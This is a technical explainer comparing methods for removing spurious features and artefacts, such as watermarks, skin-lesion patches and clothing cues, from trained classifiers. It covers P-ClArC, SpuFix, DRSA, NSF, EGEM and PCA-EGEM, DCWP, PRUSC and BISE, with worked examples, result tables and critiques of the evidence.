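Take a layer with two neurons, an artefact direction $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a reference point $\mathbf{z} = (1, 3)$. A watermarked picture has the activation $\mathbf{a} = (8, 4)$.

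- Along the artefact direction, the picture has the value 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.
- The reference point has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so the excess is 5.
- Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves $\mathbf{a}' = (5, 0)$.

The new activation has the clean value of 3 along $\mathbf{v}$. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) its value is 4, exactly as before. Mean-ablating the second neuron, which has the larger weight in $\mathbf{v}$, would have given (8, 3) and left 4.2 of the 5 units of excess in place. Removing the whole component without restoring the clean value would have given (3.2, −2.4), which has the same drawback as zero ablation. (A later passage of the paper prints the second term with a minus sign, which would make this worse.)

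The correction needs no further training. If the next layer computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b$, a developer can build the projection into its weights by replacing $\mathbf{w}$ with $\mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})\mathbf{v}$ and $b$ with $b + (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z})$.

Anders and colleagues acknowledge the strong assumption that all other features lie in directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. If this holds, clean pictures all have about the same value along $\mathbf{v}$ and pass through almost unchanged. But if a useful feature partly overlaps with $\mathbf{v}$, the projection also removes the overlapping part.

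### The original tests on ImageNet and ISIC

In the first test, on handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the training examples of one digit, so that the colour became a cue for it. They then coloured test examples of every digit. Networks with the projection were more accurate on the coloured digits than networks without it, although the results varied widely between digits. When they projected along a random direction instead, accuracy fell considerably in every case, so the benefit came from the fitted direction.

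Many natural artefacts, such as the mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, are hard to paste onto other pictures, so the researchers added them inside the network by mixing the concept activation vector into the activations. They used a pretrained VGG16 and 100 ImageNet classes, and measured the scores of the true class and the "stole" class, scaled so that the largest score for each picture had magnitude 1. Adding the vector for mannequin heads at the fourth layer of the convolutional part lowered the average score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised that of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11. On ordinary pictures, it changed the average scores by no more than 0.03.

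For ISIC, they trained a VGG16 that reached 82.15% test accuracy and fitted a vector for the coloured patches, which in this dataset appear with the benign class melanocytic nevus. On ordinary images, the network gave average probabilities of 0.97 to the true class and 0.51 to nevus. Adding the vector at layer 4 changed these probabilities to 0.30 and 0.94, and the projection then brought them to 0.96 and 0.52. The researchers reported a similar recovery at layer 10, where adding the vector had a larger effect.

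These recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because the projection cancels anything added along $\mathbf{v}$, whatever $\mathbf{v}$ represents. A test that adds $\mathbf{v}$ and then projects it out is therefore bound to show a large improvement. At the input layer on ISIC, adding $\mathbf{v}$ lowered the probability of nevus to zero, so $\mathbf{v}$ clearly did not represent a cue for nevus. The projection still raised the probability of the true class from 0.38 to 0.83.

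Anders and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They also examined heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to a prediction. In three ISIC images with real patches, the vector from layer 10 responded mainly to the patches, and after the projection the network relied less on the patch and more on the lesion. The vector from layer 4 was less precise, and the projection sometimes reduced the lesion's contribution too. In ImageNet, early layers suited simple artefacts in a fixed place, such as a border, and later layers suited variable ones, such as mannequin heads. These results don't show how often the corrected network would correctly diagnose a malignant lesion with a real patch beside it.

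Anders and colleagues tested the projection on a network that classified gender in Adience, a face dataset, with 94.02% accuracy. The network used shirt collars as a sign that a person was a man. Few women in the data wore collars, so the collar vector was fitted on pictures of men only. The vector also captured uncovered ears, which often appeared in the same pictures. On pictures of women, the projection did not reliably reduce reliance on the collar. It corrected a larger share of the network's errors than the share of correct predictions it made wrong, but there were far more correct predictions than errors, so overall accuracy fell.

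The projection filters out the artefact without giving the network a chance to learn anything in its place. A companion method, A-ClArC, instead adds the artefact to examples of all classes during fine-tuning, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class. In one version, the researchers mixed the concept activation vector into the activations half of the time for ten passes through the data, holding the earlier layers fixed so that $\mathbf{v}$ still represented the artefact. Accuracy on ordinary pictures matched that of a network fine-tuned without the vector, but both networks still relied on at least part of a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas. The researchers suspect that the pattern varied too much, or that their examples were too imprecise, for one vector to capture it.

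### SpuFix: correcting the score of one class

P-ClArC needs an artefact that someone has already found, and it removes that artefact's direction for every class at once. SpuFix, the method in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searches each ImageNet class for spurious features and removes their contribution only from that class's score. For example, it could stop snow from raising the "dog sled" score without changing how snow affects the scores of other classes.

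The final layer of a network gives class $k$ a score by multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. SpuFix keeps these products as a vector, $\boldsymbol{\psi}_k(x)$, which shows how much each neuron contributes to the score for picture $x$. It then applies principal component analysis to the vectors of all the training pictures in the class. This finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. If bird feeders appear in only some hummingbird pictures, one of the directions may correspond to feeders.

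Let $\mathbf{u}_l$ be the direction of component $l$, let $\bar{\boldsymbol{\psi}}_k$ be the class average, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a vector of ones, so that $\mathbf{1}\cdot\mathbf{u}_l$ is the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{u}_l$. The component contributes

$$s_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot\mathbf{u}_l)\;\mathbf{u}_l\cdot\bigl(\boldsymbol{\psi}_k(x) - \bar{\boldsymbol{\psi}}_k\bigr)$$

to the score. Because the directions together span the whole space, the contributions of all the components add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

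People then decide which components are spurious. The researchers used a version of ResNet50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because pictures optimised to activate such a network look like recognisable objects. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they altered a plain grey image to increase $s_l$. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A labeller looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest $s_l$, and heatmaps. The labeller marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training pictures all contained that thing, and the heatmaps highlighted areas outside the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second labeller checked the results, 322 spurious features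 in 233 classes remained.

The correction subtracts the positive contributions of the set $S_k$ of spurious components:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{s_l(x),\,0\} .$$

A picture of a bee on a feeder might score 9 for "bee" and 11 for "hummingbird", with 4 of the 11 coming from the feeder component. The correction removes those 4 points, so "hummingbird" scores 7 and the network predicts "bee". SpuFix leaves negative contributions alone because a picture without a feeder should not gain points for "hummingbird" from the correction.

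The labels also transfer to other networks. For each spurious component, the researchers used the same training images to find the direction in the second network's products that varied most closely with $s_l$. These directions need not be perpendicular, so the method first computes a separate coordinate for each one to avoid subtracting any shared part twice.

They measured the effect with their test on photographs that show a spurious feature without the object, 75 for each of 100 features. Each comparison pairs a genuine picture with one of these photographs. The spurious score in the table is the share of comparisons that a network passes, averaged over the 100 classes, and a perfect score is 1.

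| Network | Spurious score, original | Spurious score, SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy, original | ImageNet accuracy, SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

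On the robust ResNet50, the correction closed about 36% of the gap to a perfect score and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The researchers regard this loss as partly desirable, since in classes such as "puck" the cropped test picture often doesn't show the object, and the network had been guessing from the surroundings. The large gain probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the researchers had searched for the photographs using the same $s_l$ that SpuFix subtracts.

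SpuFix's gains were smaller on the other networks, closing between 6% and 21% of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. For ViT-B, pretraining on a larger set of ImageNet classes raised the spurious score by 0.067, while SpuFix raised it by 0.009. The larger set includes classes for some of the spurious objects, such as bird feeders, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds.

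### DRSA: when an artefact needs more than one direction

A watermark can vary in size, position and lettering, so one direction may not capture all of its forms. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), the method in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divides a layer's activation space into several subspaces, each containing many directions. It does not require labels for the watermark.

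The method starts from an attribution, which assigns each neuron a share of the class score, called its relevance. Write the relevance of neuron $j$ as $a_j c_j$, where $a_j$ is its activation and $c_j$ describes how the output responds to it. If the columns of a matrix $U_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span subspace $k$, the relevance of the subspace is

$$R_k = (U_k^\top \mathbf{a})\cdot(U_k^\top \mathbf{c}) .$$

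Since the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the whole space, the $R_k$ add up to the total relevance of the neurons. An optimisation then rotates the subspaces. It rewards very high relevance on some pictures, which encourages each subspace to specialise, and an even balance between subspaces, so that one doesn't take all the relevance. Including $\mathbf{c}$ keeps the search away from differences between pictures that don't affect the prediction.

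The researchers divided one layer of VGG16 into four subspaces for the "carton" class. Heatmaps showed that the fourth subspace responded to the Chinese watermark. Using that subspace's relevance to separate pictures with the watermark from those without it scored 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering ordinary heatmaps, an older way to find such artefacts, scored 0.842.

The researchers corrected the carton score by subtracting only the excess of $R_4$ over its average for cartons, $\max(0, R_4 - \mathbb{E}[R_4])$, which leaves the scores of pictures with average or low relevance unchanged. They did not subtract all of $R_4$ because they found that subspaces identified as artefacts still contained other contributions, especially negative ones, and full subtraction would delete this legitimate evidence. The subspaces may contain this mixture partly because they are large.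 In the paper's main evaluation, each of four subspaces takes a quarter of the layer's dimensions, probably far more than a watermark needs.

To test the correction, the researchers classified pictures of cartons and of four classes that the network often confused with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Pasting watermarks onto 25% of the pictures that did not show cartons lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8 points, but the researchers had to make those pictures and choose how many to use. DRSA only requires someone to look at a few heatmaps and recognise the watermark, although it can hardly help if that person misses the watermark.

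### A channel-wise transformation without group labels

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) skips this inspection. Its method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), infers that a spurious feature is present from how examples cluster in a trained network's last layer. It needs class labels but no group labels, even for choosing settings.

To justify the method, they use a model like the earlier one for training, with a core feature of strength 1 and a spurious feature of strength $B$. Let $B = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, and consider waterbirds, whose core value is 1. A waterbird on water lies at (2, 1) and one on land at (−2, 1), where the first number is the background. The average waterbird lies at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is therefore closer to the average landbird than to the average of its own class, and this identifies it as an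 exception. Li and colleagues prove that the test separates the groups in this model if

$$(2\alpha - 1)B^2 > 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the background has to be about 5% stronger than the bird.

NSF then proceeds in three steps.

1. It averages the features of the exceptions and of the other examples separately, and takes the midpoint. In the example this is (0, 1), where the average waterbird would lie if half of the waterbirds were on land.
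2. It learns a transformation that moves every example towards the midpoint for its class. The transformation is $t(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}\odot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of features, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and all classes share the same $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. In the example, the best weights are 0 for the background and 1 for the bird.
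3. It trains a new final layer on the transformed features, sampling equally from the two groups.

Li and colleagues learned the transformation from validation data and kept the rest of the network fixed. Once they had stored the features, the two training steps took 2 to 16 seconds in total. They used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, an older language model, for text. The table compares the results with standard training and with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the error of the group with the highest error.

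| Dataset and task | Worst group, standard | Worst group, NSF | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard | Average, NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| MultiNLI, logical relation between two sentences | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% | 92.3% | 87.2% |
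| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 31.2% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 89.8% | 81.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on every dataset and came close to that of group DRO on Waterbirds, without using the group labels that group DRO requires. Average accuracy fell by nearly 7 points on CelebA and 8 on CheXpert.

The transformation accounts for only part of the improvement. On Waterbirds, retraining the final layer on transformed features without balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%. Balanced sampling alone, which gives the exceptions more weight, reached 86.9% with the original features. Combining the two reached 91.4%, so the transformation added 4.5 points to balanced sampling. The exceptions also had to be identified correctly. When Li and colleagues replaced the two groups with random ones, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%, and average accuracy fell to 90.6%.

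A channel-wise transformation is also more limited than the projection in P-ClArC. It scales each neuron separately, so it can remove a spurious feature cleanly only if the neurons that encode the feature encode little else. If the same two neurons encoded both the background and the bird, in different proportions, shrinking either neuron would weaken both features. Li and colleagues found that discarding the neurons with the lowest weights in $\mathbf{w}$ gave better accuracy than discarding random ones, which suggests that, on Waterbirds, some neurons encode much more of the background than others.

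Li and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, that their method may not work for weaker spurious features. If the exceptions stay closer to the average of their own class, no second group appears, and the method leaves that class out when it learns the transformation. The eyeglasses that Mulchandani and Kim added to 10% of the men in CelebA may be such a case. Men without glasses make up 90% of their class and would probably lie near its average, so their distance from it would not indicate that the network had learned to use the glasses.

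## Pruning against features nobody has identified

Every method described so far relies on a person, a set of labelled images or a pattern in the data to identify the unwanted feature. The user whom Linhardt and colleagues describe, with someone else's network and only clean pictures, has none of these. Heatmaps do not reveal the flaw, because the network does use the cartons themselves on these pictures. The user cannot apply P-ClArC, because there are no watermarked pictures from which to fit a direction. The flaw becomes apparent only after deployment, when the network labels a watermarked crate as a carton.

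Linhardt and colleagues propose explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM) to reduce a network's reliance on features nobody has identified. The user has been able to check the parts of the network that are active on the clean pictures. A neuron that barely activates on them may respond to something the user has never seen, so EGEM shrinks its output.

### From the objective to the scaling rule

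EGEM looks for a new version of the network that gives the same explanations on the clean pictures but is otherwise as unresponsive as possible. Take one connection between two neurons. Let $a$ be the activation of the first neuron, $w$ the weight of the connection, and $d$ a measure of how strongly the prediction responds to the second neuron. In several common attribution methods, the relevance that passes through the connection is $awd$. If $w_{\text{old}}$ is the original weight, EGEM chooses the $w$ that minimises

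$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(awd - aw_{\text{old}}d)^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(wd)^2\bigr] ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the clean pictures. The first term penalises any change in the explanations. The second penalises exposure, meaning how much the network would respond if the first neuron became active. It does not contain $a$, so it applies even to a neuron that is silent on every clean picture. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

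Treating $d$ as fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$(w - w_{\text{old}})\,\mathbb{E}[a^2d^2] + \lambda w\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] = 0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2d^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2d^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]}\;w_{\text{old}} .$$

If $a$ and $d$ are also independent, $d$ cancels out. Every outgoing connection of neuron $i$ then shrinks by the same factor, so the user can leave the weights alone and multiply the neuron's activation by

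$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda} .$$

In a convolutional layer, one factor applies to a whole channel. No retraining is necessary. The explanations no longer appear in the final rule and are used only to decide which pictures count as clean. In the main experiments, the researchers counted every correctly classified picture without the artefact as clean.

The table applies the rule to three hypothetical neurons with two values of $\lambda$.

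| Neuron | $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ on clean pictures | Output kept, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Output kept, $\lambda = 0.0056$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the shape of a carton | 4 | 89% | 99.9% |
| Responds to a watermark the user has never seen | 0.01 | 2% | 64% |
| Responds to an unusual kind of carton | 0.05 | 9% | 90% |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the watermark neuron loses nearly all its influence, but so does the neuron for unusual cartons. If $\lambda$ is lowered until the carton neuron keeps 90% of its output, the watermark neuron still keeps 64%. No value of $\lambda$ separates the two well, because the rule depends only on how active a neuron is, not on what it responds to. BIFOLD's *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*, a summary from the researchers' institute in Berlin, lists more precise removal, with less damage to useful neurons, as an aim for future work.

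### Why PCA-EGEM rotates the activations first

EGEM can remove a watermark only if the neurons that respond to it respond to little else. Suppose that two neurons have an average activation of zero on clean pictures and usually rise and fall together, with a variance of 4 along the direction (1, 1) and only 0.01 along (1, −1). A watermark adds (3, −3). Each neuron has an average squared activation of about 2 on clean pictures, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ EGEM keeps 80% of both, and the watermark still adds (2.4, −2.4).

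PCA-EGEM avoids this by applying the same rule to the principal components of the clean activations, their directions of greatest variation. It subtracts the average activation, computes the value $h_k$ along each direction, multiplies it by $\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]/(\mathbb{E}[h_k^2] + \lambda)$, and converts the result back into neuron activations. In the example, it keeps 89% of the variation along (1, 1) but only 2% along (1, −1), which reduces the watermark to about (0.06, −0.06). Unlike P-ClArC, which removes a direction that must first be identified, PCA-EGEM shrinks every direction along which the clean activations vary little.

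Linhardt and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using four cues for the digit 8. EGEM worked when the cue was a few added pixels. When the cue was blur, a colour shift or a missing lower half, EGEM lowered accuracy, while PCA-EGEM did consistently well. The added pixels changed the activations of fewer neurons than the other cues did, which probably explains the difference.

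### Clean and poisoned accuracy

In the main experiments, the researchers compared the two versions of EGEM with retraining the whole network on clean pictures and with two methods that change only the last layer. They gave each method 700 correctly classified clean pictures per class, repeating pictures where a class had too few, and then measured accuracy on clean and poisoned pictures.

On MNIST, 70% of the training images of the digit 8 had three extra pixels in a corner. Adding these pixels to every test image lowered the original network's accuracy by about 30%. EGEM and PCA-EGEM nearly closed the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 4%. This task was easy, since the other methods also stayed within 4% of the original clean accuracy on both test sets.

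ISIC was harder, and every method left some reliance on the coloured patches. Only PCA-EGEM raised poisoned accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and it kept its clean accuracy. Retraining raised clean accuracy but left poisoned accuracy almost unchanged. This is to be expected, because if a neuron outputs zero on all the training pictures, the gradient for its outgoing weights is also zero, so training doesn't change them. The comparison was not a severe test of retraining, though, because the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each training step) a thousand times smaller than when they first trained the network on ISIC. Larger steps might have strengthened or weakened the response to patches.

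For ImageNet, they tested three tasks: telling cartons from crates, envelopes or packets. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on all three, except for poisoned accuracy on envelopes, where retraining did better. In a fourth task, telling mountain bikes from tandems, a grey frame surrounds 2.8% of the mountain-bike training pictures. No method improved on the original network's poisoned accuracy in this task. The researchers suggest that the frame had little influence on the original network, so the gain from removing it did not make up for the damage to other features. A user who cannot see the unwanted feature cannot tell beforehand whether a network relies on it too little for removal to help. Each task had only 100 test pictures (plus their mirror images), so small differences between methods mean little.

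The method also works on text. Linhardt and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to 25% of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 90.1% on the unaltered test reviews and 88.8% on those with the added sentence. The model had mainly picked up the "fine" in "unrefined", and without that word it did not learn to use the sentence as a shortcut.

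PCA-EGEM only reduces a network's sensitivity to features, whereas methods that fit new weights can learn another shortcut from the small clean sample, and the user may not notice that one either.

### The slack parameter and small samples

The user has to decide how strongly to prune without being able to measure poisoned accuracy. Linhardt and colleagues reduce the decision to one number, the average scaling factor in the last layer, and lower the average factor in equal steps from the first layer to the last. In a network with five layers and a final value of 0.2, the average factors would be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The user measures accuracy on held-out clean pictures for each candidate value and chooses the strongest pruning that lowers this accuracy by no more than a fixed percentage, called the slack.

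With no slack, the user may hardly prune, since almost any change slightly reduces accuracy. As slack increases, the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy usually narrows at first. Beyond a certain point, both accuracies fall together because pruning is removing features needed for the task. The researchers recommend a slack of 1–5%, with lower values for small samples, and used 5% in their main experiments.

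This is a rule of thumb, and the best value differed between tasks. On MNIST, a slack of 5% lowered accuracy by about 4% on both clean and poisoned images, whereas a slack of zero would have removed the reliance on the pixels without lowering accuracy. The user cannot discover this from clean data, because the only effect of pruning visible there is the loss of accuracy.

The researchers repeated the tests with 25 to 700 pictures per class. Even small samples usually improved poisoned accuracy considerably, but they tended to lower clean accuracy. With only 25 pictures of cartons, many useful features never appear, and the rule treats them like the watermark. More pictures usually helped, except on MNIST and the envelope task, where a slack of 5% was already too much.

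### Blond hair under hats

An experiment on CelebA shows which people are disadvantaged when pruning removes rare features. Linhardt and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair and applied PCA-EGEM using 200 pictures of each class. They kept only pictures for which at least 75% of the explanation lay in the area where hair normally appears. Then they measured recall, the share of blond people the network found, in groups defined by other attributes.

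Recall rose substantially for men and for people with neckties or goatees, groups whose recall had been low. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and the pruned network did this much less. To confirm that collars were the cause, the researchers covered the bottom of each picture with an image of a wall, and recall rose in the same groups. Overall recall hardly changed.

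Recall fell substantially for people in hats and in blurred pictures. Their hair is hard to see, so the original network had probably relied on weaker cues such as lipstick or heavy make-up. The clean sample contained few such pictures, and PCA-EGEM pruned these cues away. Whether this counts as damage depends on the user's purpose. Make-up is only indirect evidence of hair colour, but these pictures offered little other evidence, so a user who wanted to find as many blond people as possible would miss more of them after pruning.

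### DCWP: learning what to prune from the exceptions

EGEM needs data without the unwanted feature. Other researchers start from the biased training set, where the feature is common, and search the trained network for a subnetwork that relies on it less. They still do not need to know what the feature is.

In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) first explain why ordinary pruning does not find such a subnetwork. Their model has one core feature, which always matches the label, and many spurious features, each of which matches it in a share $\alpha$ of the training examples. Let $\pi_c$ be the probability of keeping the weight on the core feature, $\pi_i$ the probability of keeping the weight on spurious feature $i$, and $r_i$ the size of that weight relative to the core one. They derive an upper bound on the training error that falls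 as

$$\pi_c + (2\alpha - 1)\sum_i r_i\pi_i$$

rises. As long as $\alpha$ is above one half, keeping a spurious weight lowers the bound, so training gives no reason to prune it. On test data where the spurious features match the label half of the time, the second term vanishes and those weights bring no benefit. The way to close the gap is to give more weight to the exceptions, the examples in which the spurious feature does not match the label. For a single feature with $\alpha = 0.95$, each exception has to count 19 times. Since this is an argument about an upper bound in a linear model, it makes the failure of ordinary pruning plausible but does not prove it for deep networks.

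Debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP) puts the idea into practice without group labels.

1. It trains a separate network with a loss that emphasises easy examples, so that this network learns the shortcut. The training examples that the network gets wrong serve as the exceptions.
2. It freezes the weights of the main network and learns, for each weight, a probability of keeping it. The loss gives extra weight to the exceptions, draws the internal representations of exceptions and other examples of the same class together, and penalises the number of weights kept.
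3. It deletes the weights with a low probability and fine-tunes the rest with the same two losses.

Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 62.4% to 93.4% for digits whose colour matched their class in all but 0.5% of the training examples. A mask trained without special treatment of the exceptions reached only 61.0%, which is consistent with the theory. For hair colour on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.3%, while average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.5%. The same losses without pruning gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.9%, so pruning added about 11 points.

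The list of exceptions does not have to be accurate. In another dataset of faces, only 31% of the examples DCWP selected were true exceptions, and it found only 31% of all true exceptions. Accuracy on exceptions in the test set still rose from 52.3% to 60.4%.

### PRUSC: breaking up the clusters

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) objects to DCWP on the grounds that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, its mistakes are too few to serve as a list of exceptions. Their own base network classified about 99% of the training examples correctly, so they had to go back to an earlier stage of training to run DCWP at all. Their method, PRUSC ("pruning spurious correlations"), works from the finished network.

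PRUSC is based on the assumption that examples with the same spurious feature lie close together in the last hidden layer. It groups the training examples into eight clusters in that layer. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, the few members of other classes are probably exceptions, like a blond man in a cluster of dark-haired men. PRUSC keeps all of these and adds examples drawn evenly from the clusters. The resulting subset has equal numbers from each class and is usually about 10% of the training data.

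It then freezes the weights and learns which ones to keep, using this subset. For an example with representation $\mathbf{z}$, let $\mathbf{z}_i^+$ be the representations of examples from the same class but other clusters, and $\mathbf{z}_n^-$ those of examples from the same cluster, whatever their class. The loss includes the term

$$-\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{z}_i^+/\tau)}{\sum_p \exp(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{z}_p^+/\tau) + \sum_n \exp(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{z}_n^-/\tau)} ,$$

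where $\tau$ is a constant. The term is small when an example resembles the rest of its class more than its neighbours in the cluster. A dark-haired man with a beard should therefore move closer to dark-haired women and away from other bearded men. Weights that hold the old clusters together raise the loss, and PRUSC prunes them. It removes about half of the weights in total and then fine-tunes the rest on the same subset.

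The evidence for the assumption is weaker than Le and colleagues suggest. They report that the eight clusters on CelebA match gender slightly better than hair colour, with a purity of 97.3% against 97.0%. But dark-haired men and blond women make up 96% of the training set described in their appendix, so clusters that matched hair colour perfectly and ignored gender would still have a gender purity of about 96%.

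The results are more persuasive. The last two methods in the table use group labels, and for ISIC the researchers had to create malignant images with patches to train them. PRUSC was trained without such images.

| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | ISIC, worst group | ISIC, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.7% | 90.1% | 34.4% | 86.9% | 74.9% | 91.5% |
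| DCWP | 73.2% | 88.9% | 45.1% | 86.4% | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| PRUSC | 89.7% | 91.0% | 75.1% | 86.1% | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO | 88.7% | 93.0% | 59.0% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 88.3% | 91.3% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 91.5% | 93.7% |

PRUSC had higher worst-group accuracy than DCWP on every dataset and lost at most about two points of average accuracy compared with standard training. On Waterbirds, DCWP did worse than standard training on both measures. DCWP's CelebA figures are also lower than those Park and colleagues published, which shows how much such results depend on the base network and dataset version.

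Because PRUSC does not aim at a particular feature, it can correct several at once. Le and colleagues gave the two methods with group labels information about gender only. On blond people with beards, deep feature reweighting then reached 78.0%, group DRO 86.0% and PRUSC 92.1%, compared with 42.3% for standard training. (There are only 64 such people in the test set.)

### Whether the subnetwork was there all along

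Le and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network already contains a subnetwork that uses only the core features, but their tests on CelebA do not quite support this.

| Version | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| PRUSC | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| PRUSC without fine-tuning | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| Pruning without the cluster term, then fine-tuning | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network on the subset, no pruning | 78.9% | 87.9% |
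| Fine-tuning only the last layer on the subset, no pruning | 79.5% | 83.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the subnetwork performed no better on the worst group than the original network. Fine-tuning on the balanced subset produced most of the improvement even without pruning. Pruning with the cluster term added about ten points, while pruning without it cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning. The safer conclusion is that the right pruning makes it easier for fine-tuning to correct the network.

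*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for the stronger claim, but its method, BISE, uses more information. BISE removes whole neurons or filters and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It learns which ones to remove by giving small groups of training examples more weight and by making it hard for a second classifier to recover the spurious feature from the network's last internal layer. The paper reports that the resulting subnetworks are competitive with the best existing methods without fine-tuning, and can surpass them with it. However, both the reweighting and the second classifier need a label for the spurious feature on every training example, so BISE cannot deal with a feature that nobody has identified.

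PRUSC also lowered accuracy on blond women from 98.9% to 89.6% and on dark-haired men from 98.9% to 90.8%, as one would expect if gender had been helping the network classify these groups. The drop from 90.9% to 81.4% on older people without blond hair is harder to explain this way. Grey hair can look blond, and the pruned weights may have helped the network tell the two apart, but nobody has checked. Le and colleagues leave the question of whether pruning discards relevant information to future work.

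### Opposite assumptions about the data

The methods differ mainly in what they require of the user's data.

| Method | Data | Labels | The unwanted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGEM and PCA-EGEM | A small clean sample | Class | Must be absent |
| DCWP | The biased training set | Class | Must be present, with exceptions that a biased network gets wrong |
| PRUSC | The biased training set | Class | Must be present and strong enough to form clusters |
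| BISE | The biased training set | Class and spurious feature | Must be present and labelled |

Someone who downloads a network without its training data can use only EGEM or PCA-EGEM. PRUSC would find no watermark cluster in their clean pictures, and might break up clusters that reflect real differences between kinds of carton. Someone who has the training set can use PRUSC or DCWP but has no clean sample for EGEM, because selecting one would require knowing which pictures to leave out.

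Pruning is harder when a sample looks clean but contains an unwanted feature. Suppose that 1% of the user's pictures have a faint watermark that nobody noticed, and that the watermark neuron from the first example has an activation of 10 on them. The neuron's average squared activation is then about 1 instead of 0.01, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ EGEM keeps 67% of its output instead of 2%. PRUSC may also fail to find a separate cluster for so few watermarked pictures.

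## Why removing a component can damage useful features

PRUSC made a network worse at classifying older people without blond hair, and P-ClArC sometimes reduced the influence of a skin lesion as well as that of the patch beside it. This damage has three possible causes. One neuron may respond to both the unwanted feature and a useful one. The two features may lie along overlapping directions in the activations. Finally, the network may represent the features separately, but the developer estimates the direction to remove using data in which they occur together. The first two causes are properties of the network, known as entanglement, while the third is a measurement error that better data can correct.

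### Shared neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A watermark adds (1, 1) to their activations, and the lettering on a box adds (1, −1), so both neurons respond to both features. Zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 1) for the watermark and (0, −1) for the lettering, so each feature keeps half of its score along its original direction. The developer can avoid this damage by projecting out (1, 1) instead, which removes the whole watermark and leaves the lettering intact because the two directions are perpendicular.

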